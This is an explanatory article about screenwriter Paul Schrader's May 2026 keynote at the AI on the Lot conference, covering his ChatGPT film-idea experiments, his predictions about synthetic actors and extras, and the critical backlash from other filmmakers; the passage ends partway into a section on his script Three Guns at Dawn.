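# Paul Schrader's 2026 keynote at AI on the Lot and the backlash

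## Who Paul Schrader is and what AI on the Lot is

Paul Schrader is an American screenwriter and director, best known as the writer of *Taxi Driver* (1976). On 28 May 2026, at 79, he gave a keynote at AI on the Lot, a yearly conference in Culver City, California, about generative AI in film and television. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing material. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on a language model, a kind of generative AI that writes by predicting the next piece of text.

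Schrader had announced the speech on Facebook, and the reaction from some fellow writers and artists was "swift and hostile", according to *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference* (2026). On stage he read a film idea that ChatGPT had written in his style, asked why studios still pay extras, and looked forward to stars who are not real people. Technology executives say things like this fairly often, but it was odder to hear them from Schrader, who is known for small, personal films that people recognise as his within minutes.

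### The man in a room

Schrader grew up in a strict Calvinist family in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and saw no film until he was seventeen. He started out as a critic. In March 1969, while reviewing for the *Los Angeles Free Press*, he saw Robert Bresson's *Pickpocket*, a 75-minute film about a petty thief who keeps a diary, and came out thinking that he could make a film like that. That led him to write *Taxi Driver*, which Martin Scorsese directed. Scorsese later filmed three more of his scripts: *Raging Bull* (1980), on which Schrader shared the credit with Mardik Martin, *The Last Temptation of Christ*, and *Bringing Out the Dead* (1999). Schrader has also directed more than twenty films, including *American Gigolo* (1980), *Affliction* (1997) and *First Reformed* (2017), which cost about $3.5 million and brought him his first Academy Award nomination, for the screenplay.

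Many of the films Schrader has written are about a solitary man with a job, a journal and something on his conscience. He calls them "man in a room" stories. In *Taxi Driver* the man is a sleepless Vietnam veteran who drives a cab, in *First Reformed* he is a pastor in despair, and in *Master Gardener* (2022) he is a former white supremacist working as a horticulturist in witness protection.

Schrader has explained what he calls "the formula" for such a story, most fully in BFI's *The Gospel of Paul Schrader*, an interview about *Master Gardener*. He begins with a personal problem that also reflects something wrong in society; for *Taxi Driver* it was the loneliness of young men. Then he looks for an occupation that can represent the problem, preferably one the audience associates with a cliché he can break. Cab drivers in the films of the time were funny men who talked too much, but Schrader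 saw "a kid locked in a yellow coffin". Next he keeps the viewer to this man's point of view, using the voice from the journal and the man's daily routine, with no cutaways. After perhaps 50 minutes the man does something slightly off, then something worse. By an hour and a quarter, the viewer already identifies with a man they would not have chosen to identify with.

Schrader also leaves things out on purpose. He compares two ideas in a film to electric wires. The art is in holding them as far apart as possible while the current still jumps, because if they touch, the viewer has nothing left to do. *Master Gardener*, for example, never explains why its hero turned against his old comrades.

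Schrader describes his own method as a formula and cheerfully admits that he keeps remaking *Pickpocket*, so he ought to be easier for ChatGPT to imitate than most writers. The job, the journal and the guilt are in every plot summary of his films. But the viewer's gradual loss of sympathy and the choice of what to leave unsaid depend on timing over a whole script. In the ChatGPT experiment, Schrader read out a treatment, the prose summary of story and characters that comes before a script, and neither quality shows up much in a treatment.

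### What Schrader had said about AI before the keynote

Schrader's public enthusiasm for AI dates from one week in January 2025. On 16 January he wrote on Facebook, "I've just come to realize AI is smarter than I am" (quoted in Stanton, 2025). He compared the moment to what the chess champion Garry Kasparov must have felt in 1997 when he realised that IBM's computer Deep Blue was going to win. Later that day he said he had sent ChatGPT one of his old scripts, asked for improvements, and five seconds later received "notes as good or better than I've ever received from a film executive".

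Schrader's post of 17 January spread the most widely. He had asked ChatGPT for "an idea for Paul Schrader film", and then for ideas in the style of twelve other directors, including Ingmar Bergman, John Ford, Quentin Tarantino and David Lynch. He wrote that every idea was good, original and fleshed out, and wondered why writers should "sit around for months searching for a good idea" when a machine needs only seconds. Several followers suspected that someone had hacked his account (Perry, 2025, *Taxi Driver writer Paul Schrader asked ChatGPT for film ideas*).

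Other followers addressed his claim directly. One told him to read a few paragraphs further, where he would find "an empty vessel". Another pointed out that ChatGPT can't offer a Paul Schrader idea unless there is first a Paul Schrader, and worried that new writers who worked this way would never find a voice. TheWrap's *Paul Schrader ‘Stunned’ by ChatGPT’s Movie Ideas* added that having a Lynch-like idea is a long way from making a film as good as Lynch's.

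The Kasparov comparison is weaker than it sounds because anybody could score Deep Blue's match, whereas Schrader judged the film ideas himself, while he was still surprised. He judged the script notes against those film executives send him, which may be a low standard. Still, he has read and written a great many film ideas, so his being impressed is some evidence that these were good.

Schrader continued to post about AI in 2025. He mused on Facebook about film criticism written by AI, and he shared an AI-generated picture of himself embracing Yukio Mishima, the Japanese novelist who is the subject of his 1985 film. In October, he told *Vanity Fair*, "I think we're only two years away from the first AI feature," which would put its arrival around autumn 2027. *Paul Schrader Has the “Perfect Script” to Make His Next Film* (Ruimy, 2025) and other articles reported his next remark, that he had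 been on the phone that day about a script of his own that would be perfect "to do all AI".

In the interview, Schrader also gives his most careful account of what he thinks AI is for. The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader claims to have the "perfect script" for an AI-generated feature* reproduces the passage, in which he calls AI "just a tool". He says a novelist conveys a character's reaction in a code of words, and an actor has a code too. A filmmaker using AI becomes a "pixelator", who makes the face and then shapes its emotion as an author would in a sentence. The actor's contribution would then pass to the director. Schrader did not dwell on that, though actors were bound to notice it.

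Schrader also said that AI does better "coverage" than the average human. Ganz (2025), in *'Taxi Driver' scribe Paul Schrader has 'perfect script' for AI feature film*, took him to mean film reviews. In the film industry, the word usually means the reports that paid readers write on submitted scripts, which fits his reasoning better. He argued that a human reader often senses that whoever is paying wants a favourable verdict, and he thought AI would be free of that pressure.

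In the last episode before the keynote, Schrader wrote on Facebook in the early hours of 18 or 19 May 2026 (outlets differ on the day) that he had "procured an online AI girlfriend" to understand relations between men and women. He asked the chatbot about its programming, its creator and how explicit it was allowed to be, but it gave evasive answers. "When I persisted, she terminated our conversation," he wrote. Landymore observed in *Paul Schrader Says His AI Girlfriend Dumped Him* that Schrader had become one of his own "man in a room" characters. When a follower proposed a *Taxi Driver* sequel in which the hero scares off an AI girlfriend, Schrader replied that he liked the idea.

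Schrader's view changed over those sixteen months. In January 2025 he saw AI as a rival that was better than he was at coming up with ideas. By October he saw it as a tool for directors, and his interest had shifted from scripts to faces. The two views are compatible, since chess players lose to computers and also train with them, but the first raises worries about writers and the second mostly about actors. He also moved away from the word "original", and in the keynote he would say that AI only combines what already exists. He was plainly disappointed only in the girlfriend post, which was about a companion app, a very different product from the ones he wanted to make films with.

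Schrader remained certain that the change is coming whether anyone likes it or not, and that he has a place in it. He thought the perfect script for an all-AI film was one by Paul Schrader, and The A.V. Club remarked that even that hypothetical film had a man at a keyboard behind it. He has not softened since the keynote. In September 2026, he was planning a film around AI-generated characters, according to The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie*.

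### The conference

AI on the Lot is the project of AI LA, a Los Angeles nonprofit whose executive director in 2025 was Todd Terrazas. The first edition, in May 2023, sold out with 600 people. TheWrap's *The Great Pivot* (2025) describes studio executives there silently taking notes in the audience while independent filmmakers showed their experiments. About 850 people came in 2024, from at least 100 studios, but the studios still would not speak in public. Screen Daily reports that the organisers counted 1,256 attendees in 2025 and nearly twice as many, 2,460, in 2026.

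At the 2025 conference, three people from Amazon MGM Studios, Amazon's film and television arm, sat on a panel about using generative AI in production. Terrazas called it the first panel from a major studio on "this very taboo topic". A year later, Amazon MGM supported the conference and let it use the studio lot. Sessions took place on several soundstages there and at the nearby Culver Theater, and Schrader spoke on one of the soundstages.

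AI on the Lot ran for two days, 27 and 28 May, according to Screen Daily and the organisers' ticket page. The fullest press report of Schrader's speech gives the length as three days. Curious Refuge's *AI on the Lot 2026* explains that sponsors hold satellite events around the main programme, and those may account for the extra day.

Attendees are founders of AI companies, studio staff, producers, visual effects artists and a growing number of established directors. In 2026 the directors included Gareth Edwards (*Jurassic World: Rebirth*), David Slade (*30 Days of Night*) and Jorge Gutierrez (*The Book of Life*). Many attend to find customers, investors or collaborators. According to the same report of the speech, some came because they felt they could no longer ignore the subject. Attendees are not necessarily frequent filmgoers. When the organisers asked the 2025 audience who had seen a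 movie over the holiday weekend that had just ended, fewer than about a quarter raised a hand.

AI on the Lot promotes AI filmmaking. In its invitation to the 2024 edition, *AI on the Lot 2024*, AI LA promised to present AI filmmaking as "a legitimate production process" and more than button-pushing. Supporters of that edition included the chip maker NVIDIA and the software company Adobe. Schrader's critics were mostly on Facebook rather than in the hall, so the knowing laughter he got there is weak evidence of what Hollywood thought of him.

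### What "AI" can mean in a single scene

People in this dispute often use "AI" to mean quite different things, and a single scene is enough to show the differences. Suppose a detective meets an informer on a crowded railway platform at night.

A director may need a 1950s railway platform and a crowd but have neither. Someone types a prompt, the written instruction a user gives to a generative AI system, asking for a wet platform with a train pulling in and travellers hurrying past. Two human actors then play the scene in front of a large screen showing the image the software made. This is generative AI in its most general sense, and it is close to current practice. A session at the 2026 conference covered such backgrounds, and TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up* reports that the images can change almost in real time, even to add background characters.

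Now suppose the scene needs one more line, but the actor who plays the detective has gone home or died. The production uses software to copy the actor's face and voice and has the copy speak the line. The copy is a digital replica, a computer-made version of a particular real performer's face, body or voice. There is already a market for these replicas. During the conference, the audio company ElevenLabs announced a deal to offer paying customers the voice and likeness of Stan Lee, the late Marvel Comics writer. It had earlier made a deal with the actor Michael Caine.

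Finally, the informer is a synthetic performer, a software-generated thin man with a nervous smile who looks like an actor but copies no one in particular. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose makers caused an uproar in September 2025 by seeking an agent for her. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of film and television performers, replied that Norwood was a character from a computer program "trained on the work of countless professional performers", without permission or payment. That complaint doesn't depend on Norwood resembling any one person. A digital replica copies a specific person, who can be asked for permission and paid. People disagree about whether, for a synthetic performer, there are thousands of people to ask and pay, each of whom contributed a little, or no one.

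The travellers on the platform can be of either kind. A studio could create replicas by scanning real extras, the performers without speaking parts who fill the background of a scene, and reuse the scans. Or it could generate people who don't exist. Schrader seems to have meant the second method when he asked why studios do not "just make" their extras, and his all-AI feature would use it for the leads.

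### Why Hollywood was sore

The first AI on the Lot opened two weeks into the screenwriters' strike that began in May 2023. The actors of SAG-AFTRA went on strike that July. Both unions were in dispute with the AMPTP, which negotiates union contracts for the major studios and streaming services. Pay was the largest issue, but both unions also wanted limits on AI. Writers feared that studios would use AI to draft scripts and then pay writers less to fix them, and performers feared that a studio would scan them once and never need to hire them again. Snow (2026) wrote in *Hollywood's AI war cools off* that the strikes put AI at the centre of Hollywood's labour battle. Terrazas has said that people at the first conference were fearful because of "a lack of education", though writers' concerns about their work could also explain the fear.

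According to Snow, studios and many creative workers had moved towards cautious adoption of AI by the time Schrader spoke. People still feared for their jobs, and work in Los Angeles was already scarce. Jon Erwin, who runs a company called Innovative Dreams and spoke at the same conference, offered "What jobs?" as his answer to people in the city who worry that AI will take their jobs.

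## What Schrader said in the keynote

Schrader seems to have begun with the backlash. He told the audience on the Thursday morning that a lot of people had objected to his coming, some of them insultingly. "It was as if I shot the family dog," he said. People laughed, and *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference* describes the laughter as knowing, which suggests that many of them had heard similar things from their friends and colleagues.

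Reporters recorded only parts of the speech and disagree about some details, but together their accounts show a fairly simple argument. Schrader said that artists have always had to learn new tools, and that the newest one, AI, can also come up with the story and will soon do it well. He expected AI to replace actors next, because audiences would learn to care about AI-generated faces and producers would then have little reason to pay human actors. He found some of this exciting and was resigned to the rest.

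### Old wine and new bottles

Most of what Schrader said about the past was reassuring. He argued that artists and technology have developed together, with examples ranging from Greek statuary and the printing press to synthesizers and digital filmmaking. Artists have "plenty of old wine", he said, and are "just looking for the new bottles". He was reversing a saying from the Gospels, which warns against putting new wine into old bottles because the bottles will burst. In Schrader's version, the stories stay the same and each generation finds new forms for them.

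Then he said that AI was different: "We, as artists, are barely keeping a step ahead of the monster." He doesn't seem to have explained why AI should be more destabilising than the other tools, but his own image of the bottle and the wine suggests a reason, which is that AI can supply some of the content. People still had to decide what to print on a press or play on a synthesizer, but when Schrader asked ChatGPT for a film, it gave him at least the beginnings of one.

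### The ChatGPT experiment

Schrader introduced ChatGPT to the audience as "Alex Indigo", his nickname for it. He had asked it for a script idea for "a Paul Schrader film", according to StreamingMeme's *Paul Schrader says ChatGPT drafted a film idea in his style* (2026), which summarises an article from the film site IndieWire. He had typed almost the same words in January 2025. The prompt included no character, place or theme, so anything recognisable in the answer had to come from information the software already had about Schrader or could look up.

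The hero of the resulting treatment is a lonely man who used to campaign against pornography and now collects debts. He becomes obsessed with a younger woman who performs on a webcam for paying viewers, and his moral life collapses. Geo News (2026) describes him as a Catholic who collects medical debts and has a secret. Meade County Messenger's *Paul Schrader and the AI Conundrum* connects his obsession with a tragedy two decades earlier. These details probably all belong to one story.

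It sounds like one of his "man in a room" stories. The job suits a Schrader character, since a man who spends his days making people pay what they owe could easily have an unpaid debt of his own. The crusade against pornography resembles *Hardcore* (1979), in which a Calvinist father from Grand Rapids goes into the sex trade to look for his daughter.

The title is less certain. It is "The Collection Agency" in the fullest report and in Geo News, but "The Collection Agent" in Meade County Messenger and in Particle.news' *Paul Schrader Says Fully AI Protagonists Could Become Box‑Office Stars*. The number of outlets using each version doesn't resolve this, because some are plainly rewriting other people's articles. "Agent" would fit Schrader's habit of naming films after the hero's occupation (*Taxi Driver*, *The Card Counter*, *Master Gardener*), but a reporter who knew those films might have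 misheard "Agency" as "Agent" because of that habit.

After the first answer, Schrader asked ChatGPT for character names and possible scenes. He chose the name Elias Vane for the hero because he liked its biblical sound and its hint of private torment. Elias is the King James Bible's New Testament name for the prophet Elijah, and "Vane" sounds like "vain". Schrader, who had been writing guilty, solitary characters for fifty years, picked the name from ChatGPT's suggestions, so the experiment he described on stage already reflected a little of his own taste.

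Schrader read parts of the treatment aloud, apparently half amused and half alarmed. The voice struck him most. "I realized it had been reading my scripts," he said, and he reckoned it had read everything he had ever written in about a minute. It probably didn't happen that way, because a language model learns from text during training, which ends before anyone types a prompt. ChatGPT can also search the web while it answers, but a minute's search would find reviews and plot summaries more readily than half a century of screenplays. Still, his point that the software was writing "in my tongue" doesn't depend on how it learned to do so.

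Schrader then said that he needs four to six months to develop a screenplay idea fully, whereas ChatGPT had needed seconds. But he spends those months testing ideas, throwing some out and working at others until they get stronger or fail, and nobody had tested "The Collection Agency" that way. ChatGPT had produced something like what Schrader might have on the first morning, so it would be fairer to compare its speed with the time he takes to have a first thought, which may also be seconds. ChatGPT still has a real advantage, though a smaller one than he described, because a producer could ask it for fifty ideas in a morning and put the best three through the months of testing, while Schrader can come up with only so many ideas himself.

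Schrader said he knew that if he sent the treatment out, people would call it "second-rate Schrader", and he agreed with them. "But it's going to be first-rate Schrader soon enough," he said. He also called it "already first-rate 'NCIS'", referring to the long-running American television series about naval investigators. In StreamingMeme's summary, he also calls the idea "not bad".

Only the first part of Schrader's verdict is based on the treatment he had. The second is a forecast, and he seems to have offered no evidence for it beyond the general pace of change. The *NCIS* remark is a joke at television's expense, but it gives working writers more reason to worry than anything else in the experiment. Far more of them have earned a living from weekly murder procedurals than from Paul Schrader films, and he was telling them that the software could already do their jobs. He hadn't shown this,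 since nobody reports him using it to produce an *NCIS* episode.

### Was there a script?

Schrader called what ChatGPT had written a "script", and some headlines repeated the word. But the reports themselves describe an idea or a treatment, with names and some possible scenes, and none mentions a finished screenplay of "The Collection Agency". A treatment can be a page or two of prose, and turning it into a feature script, usually 90 to 120 pages of scenes and dialogue, takes a great deal of work.

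Schrader has come closer to describing an AI-written script on other occasions. In January 2025, a follower asked whether he was serious about writers using AI. Schrader gave the example of a 90-page script about a firefighter who has lost one child and must risk his life for a second. JoBlo's *Paul Schrader supports writers using AI to get ideas* quotes his reply, "Ask. I just did." This establishes that he asked, but not that he received 90 pages or read them.

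Singh's *Paul Schrader, the Man Who Wrote Taxi Driver, Asked AI to Write* (November 2026) gives a better account, based on an interview Schrader gave to the *Guardian*. Schrader had asked an AI for ten ideas for a Paul Schrader film. He liked five and thought three were as good as his own. He chose one, and the AI divided it into three acts and then into more than 40 scenes. When he asked for the opening scene, the AI described a house at night with a BMW outside and a break in the clouds to show how the light fell on the car. It was the sort of stage direction he would have written, and it ended about where he would have ended it. "I got scared," he said. "I walked away from the table."

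Singh doesn't connect this session with the keynote, and it may have been separate. Schrader stopped after one scene, so the longest piece of actual screenwriting in these accounts is an opening. That scene supports the remark about "my tongue" better than a treatment can, because stage directions usually show more style than a plot summary. It also makes his estimate in May look cautious. He had gone from calling the ideas "second-rate" to rating three in ten as good as his own, though he was the judge both times and was still mainly judging ideas.

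### "It combines"

Schrader then offered the writers in the audience some reassurance. "AI does not create — it combines," he said. AI can only take ideas from where they already exist, he argued, so it still needs human artists as source material. He acknowledged that one could say artists only combine things too, and that "to a degree that's a valid argument", but he said an artist still has to "come up with something".

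Schrader is in a weak position to deny the objection because he has admitted to remaking *Pickpocket*. *Taxi Driver* combines Bresson's lonely diarist with a New York cab and Schrader's own unhappiness. If that counts as creating, creating must involve something besides new ingredients, and he didn't say what.

Schrader seems to have wanted both his forecast and the reassurance that software only combines, but the two are hard to reconcile. If first-rate Schrader requires the extra something, software that only combines should stay second-rate however fast it gets, and "soon enough" is wrong. If good enough combining will do, the forecast may be right, but "it combines" is no reassurance, because combining is then enough for the best work of a major screenwriter.

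The two claims may be roughly compatible, since "first-rate Schrader" might mean a first-rate example of a kind of film that already exists. When Schrader wrote *Taxi Driver*, there were no Paul Schrader films to learn from. Now there are more than twenty, and anyone can copy the pattern, as Schrader himself has done profitably. On this reading, AI could write the next Schrader film as well as he could but still be unable to invent a new kind of film, as he did. One of his Facebook followers made a similar point in 2025.

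New writers are also more important than Schrader allowed. If AI depends on what people have already made, someone has to keep making new work, and young people are more likely to do that than established directors with a formula. Yet Schrader told them that the old way of working was over.

### The protagonist who works for nothing

Schrader's boldest prediction was about actors. He thought the money lay in "an AI protagonist, not a hybrid", which he called the "real tip of the spear", rather than in the spectacle that many people show off at AI conferences. A "hybrid" presumably meant a character, or a film, that uses software to alter a human performance without replacing it. He wanted the lead to be an entirely synthetic performer.

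Reports punctuate the next few words differently, which changes the meaning. Geo News has a full stop before "And that movie makes money", making it a flat prediction of a profit. Hayes, in *Paul Schrader Predicts AI-Generated Protagonists Will Become Box Office Stars*, has a comma there, so the breakthrough comes only when someone creates such a character *and* the film makes money. A film with a synthetic lead that nobody goes to see would not count as the breakthrough. The second reading is the more careful claim, but Schrader evidently expected a profit either way, because he went on to describe the paying audience.

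Schrader said that "carbon-based fools" like us will spend money caring about "silicon-based creations" and then want the next one. The insult is a joke, but the argument behind it is serious. Most filmgoers have never met Clint Eastwood, whose type Schrader gave as an example. They respond to light on a screen and a voice. If software can produce both, it is not obvious why their feelings should depend on the actor being a real person.

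The commercial value of a synthetic star lies in the next film. A human star becomes more expensive with every success, can turn down the sequel, and eventually gets old. With a synthetic star, Schrader said, "we know where that actor lives and he works for nothing". He also works 24 hours a day. Studios have always wanted audiences to be loyal to something the studio owns, which is one reason they like superheroes, and they would like a star they owned outright even more.

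The Eastwood example is awkward, however. Schrader was imagining an Eastwood type, and in Hayes's version a filmmaker types in a request for the new Eastwood. Such a character wouldn't copy any particular person but would owe most of his appeal to Eastwood, as one would expect from the phrase "it combines." The synthetic star, like the synthetic Schrader, would therefore depend at first on a real person's reputation.

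Schrader's own experience with AI at that point was with hybrid work. He told the audience about an AI-assisted project in which he could change scenes, shots and even the actors' appearance almost at once, without anyone having to rebuild the set or "call the actors back". This was the most practical reason for enthusiasm in the speech, and directors who have paid for reshoots on a small budget will see the appeal. But the software was changing performances that real actors had given. The project shows why a director might like AI, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would weep for an AI-generated lead.

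Several other speakers that week treated AI as a tool for people to use, according to Westfield's *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (2026). Albert Cheng, who runs the AI work at Amazon MGM Studios and so was more or less Schrader's host, was sceptical about wholly synthetic leads. "I think he's just afraid," Schrader said of him. That doesn't answer Cheng, who might be afraid and also right. TheWrap reports that Jon Erwin, when asked, also disagreed with Schrader and said that working with the actor was his "line in the sand". Hayes describes Schrader's listeners as AI converts and says the idea excited them, so even among people who had come to celebrate AI, it divided the speakers more than the audience.

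Schrader meant what he said in the keynote. The A.V. Club concludes that the all-AI film he discussed at the Venice film festival in September is almost certainly *Three Guns at Dawn*, a noir about three brothers that he wrote in 2023 and originally sold to Netflix. Geo News had reported in May that he was using generative tools to rework an old script, which may well be the same one.

### Extras, music and film schools

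Schrader had recently watched *Wicked*, the 2024 film musical, on an aeroplane, and he asked why studios were paying extras $180 a day "when they look so plastic anyway". He said studios also have to clothe and feed them and listen to their complaints when it gets too hot, and asked, "Why don't we just make them?"

The passage is structured as a comic routine, and the bit about the heat is there only for the joke. The audience chuckled, but the fullest report calls the chuckles slightly nervous, and they had been more at ease about the dog. Schrader was proposing to replace human crowds with artificial ones, for two reasons. The first is cost, since at his rate a crowd of two hundred comes to $36,000 a day, not including costumes. The second is that if the crowd already looks artificial, the viewer loses nothing when an artificial one replaces it. The proposal depends on the second reason,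 because leaving out almost anything on a film set would save money. Schrader's evidence for it was one film he had seen on an aeroplane, a fantasy full of stylised crowds in matching costumes.

Schrader seems to have been making a recommendation in the form of a joke. He asked why studios didn't stop hiring extras, without saying outright that they should, and offered no answer. Joking helps a speaker because anyone who objects looks humourless, but it is less charming to extras who rely on the $180.

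Brief accounts of the keynote include two smaller suggestions, which Schrader may have discussed at greater length. He thought AI could write simple scores, and Geo News reports that he gave true-crime documentaries as an example, where the music often only sustains a mild dread. According to Particle.news, he also thought AI could help revive old television properties. As with the *NCIS* remark, Schrader was surest of AI where he thought the existing work was routine, and he said least about the people who do that work.

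Schrader asked, "What do we have film schools for?" He said that if he ever ran one, he would start by hiring "a bunch of techies", because that was how to keep students. "You're not going to keep them by showing them old movies," he said.

Schrader was arguing about what would keep students enrolled, which is a separate question from what would make them good. On the second question, his own story counts against his argument. He became a filmmaker because he saw a French movie that was already ten years old. When ChatGPT wrote the treatment for "The Collection Agency", he could tell at once that it was second-rate because he had spent sixty years watching and writing films. A student with excellent technical training but without that experience could get the same treatment from the same software and think it was marvellous.

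"I don't have much to fear," Schrader said of his own position, two months before turning 80. He expected to ride off into the "cinematic sunset" on a broken horse called movies. He sounded less comfortable in November, when a parked BMW made him get up from the table. The two remarks are compatible, because he could feel sure that his career was safe and still dislike hearing his own sentence from someone else.

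Schrader didn't joke with the younger people in the audience. He said the horse would not carry them and told them, "You're going to have to find another way." He doesn't seem to have suggested one, apart from the techies.

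## The backlash and what the critics argued

Schrader faced hostility over AI twice in 2026, first in May, when he agreed to give the keynote, and again in September, when he described a film he wants to make with synthetic performers. The press covered the September backlash in detail, but little information is available about the one in May. *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference* attributes the May backlash to "some fellow writers and artists" but doesn't name or quote any of them. The rest of the information about it comes from Schrader's remarks on stage.

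It is unclear how many people objected, or whether they were angrier than the Facebook followers who had argued with Schrader about ChatGPT in January 2025. He also had some reason to play up the backlash, since a story about being scolded for liking AI was likely to please an audience at an AI conference. But people complained before he gave the speech, so they must have objected to his attending or to what he had already posted. They may have felt that the writer of *Taxi Driver* would make the event look respectable.

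The published criticism came later, and most of it was about older directors in general. Alison Foreman wrote an opinion piece for the film site IndieWire, which the website Feedbagel summarises as *The Generational Divide in Filmmaking*. She contrasts Schrader with Kane Parsons, the 20-year-old director of the hit horror film *Backrooms*. Far Out's *Why are older directors so excited about AI?* has the same theme and also presents Parsons favourably. It cites Schrader's ChatGPT posts and AI girlfriend against him but doesn't mention the keynote.

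By then the critics were criticizing a more prominent director, Martin Scorsese. In June Scorsese, 83, announced that he had become an adviser to Black Forest Labs, an AI company whose software can produce storyboards, the sketches directors use to plan their shots. The director Boots Riley wrote that Scorsese "doesn't give a f—k", according to TheWrap's *Boots Riley Dresses Down Martin Scorsese for Endorsing AI Company*. Several of the best arguments against Schrader's position come from people who were annoyed with Scorsese.

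### Art as a series of choices

Parsons explains the artistic objection most precisely, speaking as a viewer. He likes to search the background of a scene for small things that somebody put there. He told the podcaster Matt Belloni that when he learns generative AI made one of them, the urge to search "immediately goes away". If the artist was willing to accept one arbitrary detail, Parsons can no longer assume that the others are deliberate, even if a set decorator chose them carefully.

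Parsons doesn't enjoy using generative tools and would probably make them disappear if he could. He has nothing against computers in general. He started out on YouTube and talked to IndieWire in detail about the visual effects in *Backrooms*.

Sonny Bunch quotes Parsons at length in The Bulwark's *The Thoughtlessness of AI Filmmaking* and applies the same idea to artists. "Intentionality is all artists have," Bunch writes, and he can't see how they could outsource it and remain artists. He recalls that Scorsese, as a boy, came home from the cinema and drew what he had seen, then drew his own stories and was soon using close-ups without realising it. A boy with storyboard software would get the drawings but might not learn what Scorsese learned by making them.

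Bunch's other example is George Romero's zombie film *Day of the Dead* (1985). Tom Savini, who created the make-up effects, spent hours on each zombie at the front of a shot, spent less time on those in the middle, and gave those at the back fairly poor masks. Bunch thinks AI could not have supplied a thousand zombies to match the ones at the front, even if the images were good enough, because they would be an average of other people's zombies and not Savini's idea of one.

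The argument also partly applies to conventional films, which have always contained things that nobody chose, such as a cloud, a passer-by or a barking dog. A director who likes the bark and keeps it makes the same kind of choice as one who looks at a generated lampshade and keeps it. The difference is how much of the shot nobody chose. On a film set, somebody brought in most of what appears on camera, and if an actor's shrug wasn't the director's idea, it was at least the actor's. In a generated shot, the software fills in everything the prompt leaves out, and few directors will inspect it all.

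Schrader doesn't seem to have answered Bunch or Parsons directly, but his earlier comparison of the AI filmmaker to a novelist could serve as a reply. A director who shaped a face as carefully as a novelist shapes a sentence would make more choices than one who leaves the face to an actor. This is a good answer, but it describes a slow method, and AI first excited Schrader because it was fast. Far Out answers his complaint about the months writers spend searching for an idea by saying that searching is "what being a writer is".

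Schrader often leaves things for the viewer to supply, which makes the objection harder for him to dismiss. If he leaves a visual detail out of a prompt, the software fills it in before the viewer can.

One of Bunch's readers, a physician, commented that AI has no stakes in what it makes. The reader argued that a doctor who fails a patient feels guilty and goes on learning, while a chatbot agrees that it was wrong and tries again. That seems right about chatbots, but cameras have no stakes in a film either. Schrader has something at stake in his films, and his name goes on them whichever tools he uses.

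### What older directors owe newcomers

According to Feedbagel's summary, Foreman asks why veteran filmmakers are turning to AI rather than mentoring the next generation. Nearly everyone who starts a film career needs someone to read their script, or to give them a small job and let them watch, and established directors are well placed to do it. Schrader was a young critic when he wrote *Taxi Driver*, and he needed other people to take it up. If directors of his standing give beginners' work to software, they save some money but close the route by which many of them entered the industry.

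The nearest thing to a reply from Schrader is his warning to younger filmmakers that they would have to find another way. If he is right about what is coming, his frankness has some value, because a mentor who trained people for disappearing jobs would not be helping them.

Schrader could also experiment with ChatGPT and still mentor students by reading their scripts. The complaint is strongest where the software does a job that a beginner would have done, which is why Scorsese's storyboards upset people so much.

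Parsons fits this argument slightly awkwardly. He found an audience on YouTube as a teenager, without waiting for a famous director to take an interest in him, and the studio A24 then released his film. His career may be the best example of the other way that Schrader couldn't describe.

### Nothing left to lose

Far Out makes the harsher argument that directors of Schrader's age can be relaxed about AI because they proved their talent decades ago and won't live to see the worst of it. Younger artists, it says, will have to compete with the software and put up with accusations of using it. It suggests that if David Lynch had made *Blue Velvet* in 2026, people would have speculated that an AI had hallucinated it.

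The point about suspicion is the more original one, and Parsons's own reaction shows how it would work. He stops looking closely once he knows that a film contains generated material, and a viewer who merely suspects it may do the same. A young director who placed every lampshade by hand would then lose the benefit of that work. Schrader doesn't face this risk with *Taxi Driver*, which he wrote decades before ChatGPT existed.

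Schrader had conceded on stage that he had less to fear than the young people listening. He treated this as good luck, but Far Out sees it as part of what is wrong with his enthusiasm.

Having nothing to lose doesn't make Schrader's forecast wrong, and may make it more honest, since people whose wages depend on the answer are under pressure too. It matters more when he recommends something, as he did with extras, because the savings would come at other people's expense.

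Age also explains less than these articles suggest. Far Out itself places Ridley Scott and James Cameron, both over 70, "arguably on the right side of history", although Scott has defended using AI to create a rhinoceros for *Gladiator II*. In November, David Fincher, who is in his sixties, defended his use of AI in *Cliff Booth* (The Playlist, *David Fincher Says A.I. Isn’t “Hurting Cinema,” Defends Its Use*, 2026). The same week, Rian Johnson, who is about ten years younger and also established enough to speak freely, condemned generative AI (The Playlist, *Rian Johnson On His Next Sci-Fi Thriller, Rejecting AI, His Netflix Deal*, 2026).

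### Jorge Gutierrez withdraws

The day before Schrader's speech, the animator Jorge Gutierrez presented *Punky Duck* at the same conference. The children's series, about alien invasions and giant monsters in Los Angeles, was one of the first three backed by Amazon's new fund for AI productions. Gutierrez told the audience, "The secret sauce is humans," and urged artists to learn the technology.

On 29 May, two days after presenting the series, Gutierrez announced on social media that he was leaving the programme and would not make the series. His statement appears in an update to creativetechorbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*. He said he had meant to showcase the artists driving the technology, offered his "sincerest apology to those I upset" and promised to try harder. The apology implies an angry response, but creativetechorbit doesn't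 describe it, so here too the best evidence of the backlash comes from its target.

Gutierrez had taken a milder position than Schrader. He wanted artists in charge of the software, while Schrader looked forward to an AI leading man who would work without pay. Yet Gutierrez gave up a series, and Schrader delivered his speech and joked about the complaints.

Their circumstances probably account for much of the difference. Animation takes a lot of artists, and Gutierrez may well have upset colleagues he hoped to work with again. He had also said he wanted to help artists, so those who objected were judging him by his own standard. Schrader writes alone, makes fairly small films and has never presented his interest in AI as a service to anyone. He also had less to endure, because a keynote is over in an hour or so, while Gutierrez could have faced years of criticism as he made *Punky Duck*.

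Two cases can't establish much, and Gutierrez may also have had private reasons. But they suggest that online pressure works best on people who already share some of the critics' values. If that is generally true, such pressure is a risky way to resist AI, because it will tend to drive out directors who would have insisted on hiring artists and leave the work to those who don't care what artists think.

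### *Three Guns at Dawn*

The second backlash concerned a script that Schrader wrote during the 2023 strikes. *Three Guns at Dawn* is about three brothers in South Central Los Angeles trying to kill one another. One is a corrupt policeman and another is a drug dealer. Reports differ on whether the third is a serial killer or a sexual criminal.

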